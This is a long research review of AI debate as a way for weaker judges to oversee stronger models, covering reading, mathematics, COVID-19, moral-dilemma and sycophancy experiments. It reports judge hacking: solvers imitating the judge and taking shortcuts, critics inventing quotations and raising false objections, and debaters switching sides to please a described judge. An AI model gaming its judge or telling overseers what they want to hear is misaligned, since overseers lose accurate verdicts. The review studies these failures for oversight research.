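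The researchers made debaters more persuasive without retraining them, by generating up to sixteen versions of each speech and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. The judge became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. With the strongest debaters, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 54% after consultancy and 48% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

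Selecting for persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, as Irving and colleagues' central claim predicts. But the verified quotes probably mattered a lot. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, a debater with the wrong answer could have made up a different story to fit it.

Picking the best of sixteen speeches is also much milder than training. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic described training debaters on the same kind of task. The debaters won more often, but the judge's accuracy did not rise strongly as they improved. A year later, Arnesen and colleagues found that self-play raised their debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, while the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. They found no such gain from training consultants to win.

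After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words in its speeches, which let the judge see more of the story. The trained consultant seemed to quote less, and its second speech mostly repeated quotes from its first. The debaters that did best with the training judge also did best with a different AI judge, but this relationship was much weaker for consultants. The consultants had probably learned what worked on one particular judge.

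Refutation doesn't seem to have contributed much. When Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, the judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% for debate. Debates with only one turn, where neither debater could reply, worked as well as debates with two. Most of the benefit came from seeing evidence for both answers. Irving and colleagues' claim is about refuting lies, so these debates barely tested it.

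### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

A judge who can't read the story lacks information that the debaters have. Kenton and colleagues instead studied a judge that sees the whole problem but is worse at solving it. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained during the experiment, as the judge. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge.

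A single model plays both solver and critic, and the judge's eight votes on whether the final answer is correct are divided between the two roles as reward. For comparison, the researchers trained one solver with the same judge but no critic, and another with the answer key as the reward. When the judge supplied the reward, they used the key only to measure the effect of training.

On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% with the answer key. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between rewarding the solver with a fallible judge and rewarding it for right answers. But two percentage points is a small improvement, and Kenton and colleagues care more about what happened after the peak.

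Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. The researchers measured reliability by correlating the verdicts with the answer key. The correlation is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than chance. They used it instead of the judge's accuracy because a judge that approves everything has high accuracy when most answers are right. With a critic, the correlation held up for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop training.

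The solver without an opponent had found some crude tricks. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that imitated the judge or a critic. The solver also took mathematical shortcuts or declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic in the game, the solver still took shortcuts but didn't imitate the judge or a critic.

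Slower learning may explain some of this difference. To keep two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A solver that learns more slowly will also take longer to discover how to fool the judge. It's less obvious why slower learning would produce a higher peak.

The experiments also tested instructions that conflicted with the reward. The researchers told the critic to be an "Honest Broker", which meant confirming correct solutions and criticizing only errors that matter. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved the same way as a critic told to make the strongest case against the solution. In another experiment they told the solver to give wrong answers. At first it complied, sometimes giving itself away with remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give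 a wrong answer". After training it solved the problems about as well as a solver with normal instructions. The verdict-based reward made the solver more truthful than it was told to be and the critic less truthful.

### What the critic learned

The success depended on limiting the length of the critic's speeches. Kenton and colleagues explain in a separate account of the work that, without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long speeches, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words restored the balance between the two. The researchers think that, with current models, debate training probably leads players to hack the judge unless designers restrict them.

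Even with the limits, much of what the critic learned was bluster. It pointed out the solver's skipped steps and unjustified claims, but it also used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that the judge must reject the solution because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw". Sometimes it quibbled about the problem's wording, for instance over whether the numbers should be real or complex. These quibbles won a few votes but rarely a majority.

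The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it voted and limited its response to under fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's verdicts and the solver's accuracy, although the solver used its reply to shout and make accusations of its own.

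Kenton and colleagues can tolerate much of this because they keep only the solver's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a motivated defense attorney, who should make the strongest case against the solution whether or not it is correct. On this view, a critic that lies may still be doing its job if the solver learns to give answers that survive the attack. This aim is narrower than that of Irving and colleagues, who hoped in 2018 that honesty would be the winning strategy for both debaters. The 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error.

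Another of their findings suggests that judge hacking could spread. When they repeated the training with only a fifth of the problems, gains in convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than gains in mathematics did, possibly because the judge makes similar mistakes on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a debater could learn a trick from a few questions where it works and use it on all the others.

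### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a similar concurrent experiment, which also used mathematics problems and a weaker AI judge. There too the solver's accuracy rose during training, but the critic learned to make spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic agreed with the solution in its first speech and then attacked it in its last, when the solver could no longer answer.

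A solver can learn mathematics even from a judge that is getting worse. Suppose the critic bluffs so well that the judge accepts only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The training method compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Right answers still score higher on average than wrong ones, so they become more common. The critic's bluffing seriously harms the solver only when it narrows the gap between their scores so far that the solver has nothing left to learn from.

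The critic's behavior may have gotten so much worse here because the problems were easy. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of them and judge most solutions correctly before training. The other team had to limit how long the model could reason to leave room for improvement. If 90% of solutions are right, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of its debates before a judge who makes no mistakes. Any further wins have to come from false objections. Harder problems give the critic more real errors to find, but the incentive to object falsely remains whenever the solution is right.

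### A critic worth listening to

Elasky and colleagues ran their experiments without training any models. A stronger model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem, a critic wrote whether it agreed with the answer and why, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was right. The critic was free to agree, and it wasn't rewarded for changing the judge's decision.

Debate gave better verdicts than open consultancy with three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. It made no difference with the other two. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. Neither was true of the other two pairs. In one of those two, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct consultancy verdicts that the researchers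 reviewed. With a critic present, that fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge summarized the critic's claims instead of testing them.

With only five pairs, these conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. In a later update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added mathematics problems. The judge's accuracy on these was 1.5 to 5 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with about 11 points on the logic puzzles.

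The update also casts doubt on how much the judges were checking. For one pair of models from the successful group, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop may come from harder questions, which both models would be more likely to get wrong. But Elasky and colleagues think the judges were probably often "rubber stamping" a better-informed critic. That works well as long as the critic is honest. If training rewards the critic whenever the judge rejects an answer, a judge that habitually believes the critic is about the easiest to exploit.

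Julian Michael, who led the earlier study of human debaters and consultants, objected on similar grounds that this wasn't adversarial debate and "sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an automated marker with some extra help. His objection seems right about the central claim, since nobody in these experiments had a reason to lie. The experiments do show that a useful critic has to know something the judge doesn't.

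### Why the results differ

In the reading experiments, the debaters could show the judge genuine passages from a story it had never seen. Informing the judge therefore tended to help them win, and self-play led them to quote more. In the mathematics experiments, the judge had the whole problem from the start. A critic could help only by pointing out an error, and it could point to a nonexistent error in much the same way.

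How hard the debaters optimize also matters. In a 2026 study of debate, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many programming answers and picked the ones the judge scored highest. With no critic, this raised the win rate but lowered the share of correct answers. When a critic was added, the win rate fell and the share of correct answers rose. Also picking the most damaging critiques made almost no difference, so a critic that simply followed its prompt seemed to be enough.

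In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a solver trained against a fixed critic did no better than one with no critic. The two results may be compatible. A solver has little chance to find a fixed critic's weaknesses when it only picks the best of twenty answers, but plenty when it trains for thousands of debates. Arcadia Alignment itself suggests that it may not have optimized the solver hard enough for a better critic to matter. Its main experiments also used only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

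Similar behavior can look like success or failure depending on how it is scored. The concurrent mathematics experiment looks like a success if we consider only the solver's accuracy, but the verdicts show judge hacking. Which measure matters more depends on what the system is for. A hostile and sometimes dishonest critic may be acceptable in training if users will see only the solver's answer, but if they will read the debate to make up their own minds, they will see the critic's bluffs too.

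All these experiments used questions with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues warn that on value judgments, which lack an objective standard, an AI judge may find it substantially harder to tell a persuasive or flattering argument from a sound one. A judge can redo a line of arithmetic that the critic challenges, but can't check a disputed moral premise in the same way.

With the answer key, the researchers could also see that something had gone wrong when the critic began winning nearly every mathematics debate. If a critic began winning nearly every debate against the view that buying eggs from caged hens is "not wrong", they might well be suspicious, but they would have no accuracy figure to help them judge whether the critic had found a trick or a good argument.

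## Can debate move human judges off mistaken starting beliefs?

The judges in the training experiments had little reason to care which answer was right. On vaccines and masks, however, people already have opinions when they come to judge a debate. Factual questions about these topics are therefore more like the hen question, but they still have known answers, so researchers can check whether a debate corrects a judge's mistaken belief or strengthens it.

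### Claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and picked 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were skeptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones.

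In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a judge first rated a claim "true" or "false" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them before answering again. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for a randomly chosen side. The AI systems could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, but the judges saw only the arguments. The published version covers both COVID-19 and climate change. In the first version, only AI judges saw the climate claims, and the human results that follow are for COVID-19.

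Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Rahman and colleagues report an improvement of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for skeptics, but these figures are debate's lead over consultancy in final accuracy. Both groups gained about seven points over their first answers with debate. Mainstream judges went from 64.2% to 71.1%, and skeptics from 62.0% to 69.0%. The leads differ because mainstream judges fell to 55.9% with consultancy, while skeptics rose to 64.3%. Debate's 4.7-point lead among skeptics could easily be due to chance.

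The skeptics were also almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before they read anything, so their general view of the pandemic evidently had little effect on how they judged most of the specific claims. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether debate corrects mistaken answers than of whether it corrects mistaken worldviews.

Another weakness is that the comparison with consultancy favors debate. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, preferring people who had engaged thoughtfully. This probably doesn't explain the whole ten-point gap, because accuracy before the sessions was similar in both conditions.

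### Discoveries that half the judges didn't believe in

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes closer to studying mistaken worldviews. It uses ten scientific and technological developments that many people haven't heard of, such as mirror-image molecules and photographs of black holes. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for instance about whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers kept the number of participants who chose the true statement roughly equal to the number who chose the false one.

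The participant then chose between two more specific statements. For supersonic flight, the choices were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up on the idea. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated these statements in three short speeches each, without knowing what the participant believed. The participant then chose again.

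Each debater had to argue from the general view that matched its side. The one defending the false statement about American policy therefore denied that reliable supersonic airliners existed, and told the judge, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The conclusion follows, but the premise is false. The opposing debater had already mentioned Concorde, but the instructions ruled out looking it up, so a judge who had never heard of it had to decide which debater was making things up.

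The study had 507 participants across five conditions. The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 who read a debate and then answered the same question again on their own. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

Judges who started with the false general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, and those who started with the true belief improved from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change is statistically significant on its own, and the first group was still wrong more often than right.

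The debates do seem to have moved people toward the truth, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer switched away from it. If people had just been guessing again, both groups would have switched at about the same rate. The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92) is weaker evidence, because a group that starts below 50% can improve just by guessing again, and coin flips would do at least this well about one time in eleven.

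It is less clear whether the debates changed anyone's general belief. Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic, for example, about a later air accident instead of American policy. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. That difference could be due to chance.

### Keeping the right answers

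Both experiments look different when the published percentages are turned into shares of the answers that started out wrong or right.

| Judges and condition | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| COVID-19, skeptics, debate | 46% | 17% |
| COVID-19, skeptics, consultancy | 49% | 25% |
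| Scientific discoveries, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Scientific discoveries, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

Debate corrected about as many of the judges' mistakes as consultancy, in which a single adviser was right only half the time. Debate's whole advantage was that judges more often kept answers that were already right.

Consultants could easily change these judges' minds in either direction. Judges who were wrong about COVID-19 came around 75% of the time when a consultant on the true side contradicted them, and judges who were right gave in 51% of the time when a consultant on the false side did. In a debate, an opponent gave the judges who were right a reason to keep their view.

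Debate may still be useful when a single AI adviser is usually right, because people checking its answers can miss the errors. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 people difficult questions on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about twenty minutes checking it online. Their confidence in the AI's answer rose after this research, even when the answer was wrong. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took that as confirmation.

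A debate opponent is meant to supply the contradiction that these people failed to find. Recchia and colleagues didn't test a multi-round debate, but in an earlier experiment they showed some participants one AI-written argument for each answer. Those participants, who could also question the AI, were right 73% of the time, no better than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time. A judge who knows little about the subject may do best simply to believe such an AI, but then the judge isn't supervising it.

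### How firmly the judge holds the answer

A debate is less likely to correct a mistake that the judge is sure of. In the COVID-19 experiment, debates corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence, and 33% of those held with strong confidence. The 62% figure may rest on as few as 13 answers. In the experiment on scientific discoveries, less confident judges gained about four percentage points more than confident ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both results fit this pattern, which matters a lot to the case for debate, but they are weak evidence for it.

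Belief bias is one explanation, since it would make a confident judge mistake a strong objection for a weak one. But confident people also know more on average, and people who know more should change their minds less. Neither study can separate the two explanations. Separating them would require something like showing judges equally good arguments for conclusions they like and conclusions they don't.

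The judges' confidence carried some information. On scientific discoveries, judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in the same pool. Rahman and colleagues assessed the judges' confidence using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who answered "50%" every time would score 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after debate (0.231) and worse after consultancy (0.335).

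A false general belief had a different effect from high confidence. Debates corrected 13 of 36 wrong answers among judges who held the false belief about a discovery and 6 of 18 among those who held the true belief, about a third in each group. With numbers this small the real rates could differ, but there is no sign that the false belief made individual mistakes harder to correct. It did produce twice as many initial mistakes, and since most mistakes remained after the debate, the final verdicts still leaned toward what the judges had believed.

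### What the debaters would have earned

Nobody trained the debaters in these experiments, but the verdicts show which debaters a verdict-based reward would have favored. The debater defending the true statement won 33 of 47 verdicts from judges who held the true general belief and 20 of 45 from judges who held the false one.

Suppose a debater could find out the judge's general belief and then choose its side. It would have won 53 of the 92 verdicts by always defending the true statement, and 58 by always defending the statement that fitted the judge's belief. The difference of five verdicts could be luck, and the calculation assumes that the arguments would have worked just as well. Still, matching the judge's belief regardless of the truth would have earned more reward here, and a debater could learn to do this from rewards alone if it had some clue to what each judge believed.

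The COVID-19 results don't show this incentive. The true side won about 70% of verdicts among both skeptics and mainstream judges, so a debater would have gained nothing by finding out which kind of judge it faced. The results seem to differ because of how closely the judge's general belief was tied to the question under debate. Whether supersonic airliners existed bears directly on whether a government could have banned them, while an opinion about the origin of a virus has little bearing on questions about cloth masks.

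### Three judges instead of one

After the judging, the researchers also grouped people who had read the same debate about a discovery into 72 panels of three and combined their verdicts. With a simple majority vote, the panels' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for human judges in the study.

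Voting contributed only part of this. People answering alone after a debate, from a pool that largely overlaps with the panels, were right about 61% of the time, so weighting and counting the votes added roughly four points.

The average also combines two very different results. With weighted voting, panels were right 86.1% of the time when most members held the true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time when most held the false one, the same as single judges with a false belief. A panel can average out mistakes that its members make independently, but most members of these panels shared the same false belief.

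In another condition, small groups discussed the question in an online chat for three to ten minutes after reading the debate. This didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

### AI judges with a planted belief

AI judges would give most of the verdicts in actual training, so it matters whether they respond to debate as people do. The models in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* already had most of the facts right before any debate, and the better ones chose the right statement around 85% to 93% of the time. To study mistaken beliefs, the researchers therefore had to plant them by telling each model in its instructions what it believed. The table compares human judges who held the false belief with AI judges who were given it.

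| Judge with a false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 moved further toward the falsehood. Gemini 2.5 Pro moved clearly toward the truth, GPT-4o moved less in the same direction, and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Claude's drop in the table could be chance, but its accuracy fell more, from 14.7% to 5.6%, when the question asked after the debate differed from the one debated. All five models became more accurate when the planted belief was true. So for Claude and GPT-5.2, debate mainly brought the verdict into line with the belief in the instructions.

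The format of the debates may have encouraged this. Because each debater had to argue from a general view, the speeches made clear which answer went with which belief. A model trying to stay in character would find it easier to pick the matching answer after reading them. The researchers acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how a model balanced staying in character against being allowed to revise the belief, rather than how it weighs evidence.

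Rahman and colleagues got a much more favorable result with a milder method. They gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 opinions of their human judges and asked it to judge as each person would. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time after debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for GPT-4o with no persona. Perhaps a model given a description of a person can still use what it knows, while a model given a direct statement of belief takes it as an instruction to set that knowledge aside.

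Accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters knew the judge's persona and could adapt their arguments to it, and 77.3% when they didn't know it, so this knowledge didn't visibly reduce accuracy. But the experimenters had assigned the sides, and neither debater had trained against these judges.

When a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, a judge who alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different models and personas, lone judges gave up right answers 19% of the time and wrong answers 26% of the time. This reversal could be chance in panels of three, but it was clearer in panels of seven.

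### Style in detective stories

Verdicts depend on more than the evidence and the judge's prior. Liu and colleagues wanted to know how much the way an argument is presented could affect a verdict, so they chose questions on which the judges had no prior. The debates were about short detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers of the story had most often blamed. The judges hadn't read the story, and they got a small bonus for naming the right person.

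The experiment used four stories and 68 debates. In four debates, both sides argued plainly. In the rest, one side's later speeches used a rhetorical device meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, while the other side's speeches were unchanged. The devices concerned framing, reasoning, wording and length. The researchers gave them equally often to the side accusing the culprit and the side accusing the innocent suspect.

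Each of the 369 participants judged one debate. The 8.6-point shift toward the side with the device has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant by itself. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that devices of this sort work as a group, but very little evidence about which ones matter.

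The researchers also screened every candidate debate with six AI models, keeping it only if the device changed at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none in the other. The 8.6 points may therefore be a fair guide to what training would produce, since training also selects from many speeches those that sway a judge, but they shouldn't be read as the effect of an average piece of rhetoric. The speeches selected for their effect on AI judges also worked on people.

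The 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a device to slant the debate chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This may not mean that training judges to spot tricks would help, because the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict. People who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased.

The order of the speeches seemed to matter even more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two figures come from different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been easier. The two figures average 52%, close to a coin flip, which suggests that these debates gave judges little help in finding the culprit.

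An 8.6-point swing is slightly larger than the seven points that debate added to accuracy on COVID-19 claims. But the tasks were very different, and style may have less effect on judges who already have an opinion. Liu and colleagues also gave the device to only one side at a time, whereas both sides would learn it in self-play.

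## On moral questions, do AI debaters argue toward the judge's existing views?

In the debates about COVID-19 and scientific discoveries, the experimenters assigned the sides, so no debater could win by adopting the judge's opinion. Carro and colleagues asked moral questions and let the debaters choose their sides.

### Choosing a side for a described judge

The researchers began with 300 questions from three existing collections. Most were short moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass the exam. Fifty were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. To establish each model's own view, they asked it every question several times, insisted on a clear answer, and then reworded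 the question. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145.

For these questions, researchers wrote descriptions of judges who would probably disagree with the model. In one case, the model had put duty above retribution, so the judge was described as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The model then read the question, the description and the two possible answers, and chose which answer to defend.

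When given a description of the judge, all four models often picked the answer they had earlier rejected. They rarely did so without one, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

The models were instructed to convince the judge and win the game. A student debater would probably switch sides too under those instructions. The result shows that these models can guess which side a person will favor and that they use the guess when told to win, but it is weaker evidence of what they would do without that instruction. However, a verdict-based reward also favors winning over sincerity, so training could push debaters in the same direction.

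Every judge described to the models disagreed with them. The experiment included no judge who agreed with them or whose traits were irrelevant to the question, so it can't rule out that any description would have changed the models' answers. That seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, but the extra conditions would have been easy to run.

On this evidence, a model that thinks buying eggs from caged hens is wrong would often defend "not wrong" if it expected the judge to prefer that answer. Carro and colleagues assigned the other answer to the opponent, so each answer always had a defender.

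### The judge who actually decided

A different AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, decided every debate in place of the judges described to the debaters. It had instructions to be analytical and objective, and no persona. The experiment therefore can't show whether switching sides helped debaters, because a debater that had switched to please a vindictive judge had to defend its new position before a judge that had not been told to be vindictive.

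Haiku's verdicts still depended heavily on which answer was being defended. The researchers had it decide each question many times, with different debaters. On average, it chose the answer it favored more often on a question in 77.7% of consultancies, 85.9% of debates where the debaters spoke in turn, and 84.5% of debates where they wrote their speeches simultaneously. A judge who flipped coins would also score above 50%, because one answer usually comes out ahead by luck, but with 8, 12 and 24 verdicts per question, the averages would be only about 64%, 61% and 58%.

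The debaters' skill mattered less often. In the simultaneous debates, each pair of models argued both sides of every question, which gives 870 match-ups. Apparently only 185 of these remained after the researchers removed ties. In the rest, neither model beat the other overall, as one would expect if the side a model argued usually decided the verdict.

Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. That is plausible, but they never asked the judge, Haiku, for a verdict before the debate. Haiku may instead have kept choosing the same answer because it had better arguments. One question asks whether a judge should take a bribe to let a guilty defendant go, and it would be worrying if the verdict depended on who was debating.

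Several other questions were equally one-sided, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have. Dropping the questions that models answered inconsistently probably made the set even easier. Many of the 145 questions are therefore not contested the way the hen question is.

Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When debaters spoke in turn, the second could answer the first in every round and had the last word. For five of the six pairs of models, the second speaker won far more than half of the 290 debates. In the detective-story experiment, the first speaker seemed to have the advantage. In Kovařík and Carey's work on feature debate, a large effect of speaking order was a warning that a debate wasn't tracking the truth, and that warning would apply to these debates.

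### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Carro and colleagues also compared how well each model did when defending its own view and when defending the opposite one. They used Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a bigger gap between two players means a more predictable winner. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their own views, and consultants also won more often when they did so. The researchers take this as support for the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because they count a debater as lying when it defends an answer it rejects.

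But the judge may have shared the debaters' views. AI companies train their models on much of the same text and toward similar standards of conduct, so Haiku probably agreed with the debaters on most of these questions. A debater would then win more often when defending its own view, even if it argued equally well for both sides.

The sincere side may also have been easier to defend. Arguing against accepting a bribe takes less ingenuity than arguing for it, whatever the speaker believes.

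A third possibility is that the instructions for writing speeches affected the arguments, because they repeated the description of the judge. That description implied that the judge would disagree with the model's own view, so a model defending that view had reason to look for arguments that would persuade an opponent. A model defending the opposite view could appeal to the described judge's taste for revenge. Haiku, which had no such taste, would probably find those appeals weak.

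The researchers also had GPT-5 compare speeches that the same model had written for and against its own view on the same question. GPT-5 rated the speeches against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence, which counts against the idea that insincerity makes arguments worse. Carro and colleagues point out that human lies often take more effort and come out more elaborate, though they doubt how far this applies to AI. An unpopular answer may also just need more explanation and more examples. The sincere speeches won more often even though GPT-5 didn't rate them as better, which fits a judge that already agreed with them.

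Some evidence counts against the shared-views explanation. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which models agreed little with each other on moral judgments. But Carro and colleagues kept only questions with stable answers, and could sort them by the norm the models put first. For instance, the models always ranked obeying the law above keeping a promise. The models probably agree with each other more on these questions than on messier ones.

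An experiment could separate the effect of sincerity from the effect of sharing the judge's views by keeping the answer and the judge the same and changing only whether the speaker believes the answer. Suppose model A thinks buying the hens' eggs is wrong and model B doesn't. Each argues both sides against the same opponent. The judge leans toward "not wrong", and neither model knows the judge's views. The win rates below are invented.

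| Debater and side | If sincerity helps | If only the judge's views matter |
|---|---|---|
| A defends "wrong" and believes it | 40% | 30% |
| B defends "wrong" without believing it | 20% | 30% |
| A defends "not wrong" without believing it | 60% | 70% |
| B defends "not wrong" and believes it | 80% | 70% |

Comparing models A and B on the same side removes the effect of the judge's prior and of how hard that side is to defend. Having each model argue both sides removes any difference in general skill. The experiment needs many questions on which the two models disagree, because a single question would be weak evidence. Carro and colleagues published their data, so someone could already attempt part of this comparison if their four debaters disagreed often enough.

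An experimenter could also vary the judges' moral views by planting beliefs like those in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The experimenter would give half the judges the debaters' own view and half the opposite view, without telling the debaters. If sincere speeches kept their advantage with both groups, sincerity would probably be the cause. If the advantage moved to whichever side the judge had been told to believe, shared views would explain it better. Human judges who really disagree would provide a better test, because AI judges may treat a planted belief as an instruction.

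### What moves a human audience

Evidence from human readers makes it more plausible that debaters gain by arguing for the judge's side. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, tried to separate the effect of a debater's language from that of the reader's political and religious ideology, and found that prior beliefs linked to ideology mattered more than language. Their data came from debate.org, where two people debate and an audience votes on the winner. Voters could list their politics, religion and stance on issues such as abortion, so researchers could compare these with their votes. *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes a collection of 78,000 debates from the same site.

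Voters on a website may behave more like supporters than like judges told to weigh both cases. The comparison also depends on how well researchers can measure language, and counting words or phrases may miss a very good argument. Even so, a debater seeking those votes would have had good reason to check the voters' profiles before choosing a side.

A debater can also keep its answer and change its premises. Social psychologists call one version of this moral reframing, which means arguing for a position from the audience's moral values instead of one's own. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested it in 2015 on political issues including same-sex marriage and military spending. People tended to argue from their own values, but arguments based on the other side's values were usually more persuasive to that side. In the hen debate, a speaker defending "wrong" before two judges might talk about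 suffering to one and about a farmer's traditional duty to look after animals to the other.

*Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) describes work from 2021 in which Alshomary and colleagues used language models to generate claims about abortion and gay marriage that suited an audience's beliefs. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters a description of the judge and told them to use persuasive rhetoric, so the debaters could have chosen premises to match the judge's views. But the researchers measured which side the debaters chose and didn't analyze how they fitted their premises to the judge. In the COVID-19 debates, Rahman and colleagues found that the most common strategy was pointing to conflicting evidence, whatever the judge's prior beliefs. A moral debate may offer less evidence of that kind and more freedom to choose premises.

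### Agreeing with both sides of a quarrel

A debater can often guess what a judge would like to hear, much as a chatbot can with its user. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much "sycophancy".

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, tested whether models side with whoever is telling the story. They took 1,591 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all by writers the forum had cleared of blame, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. A model then read the two versions separately and answered only whether the writer was at fault. Across 11 models, the answer to both people was "not at fault" in 48% of cases. Cheng and colleagues call this moral sycophancy.

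The 48% may overstate moral sycophancy. A model that answered at random would clear both people 25% of the time, and one that rarely blamed anyone would clear both much more often, regardless of who was asking. The retelling can also leave out whatever made the other person guilty. Alexis Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (2026), found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though plenty of moral sycophancy remained.

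*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* compared what seven models told users with how the models evaluated the same acts independently. The answers to users shifted toward agreement or toward taking no position, so general leniency probably isn't the whole explanation.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) repeated the Reddit test on newer models with 1,000 pairs of stories. They tested each model through its API, which programmers use, and through the consumer website. The table gives the share of quarrels in which the model cleared both people.

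| Model | API | Consumer website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11% | 21% |
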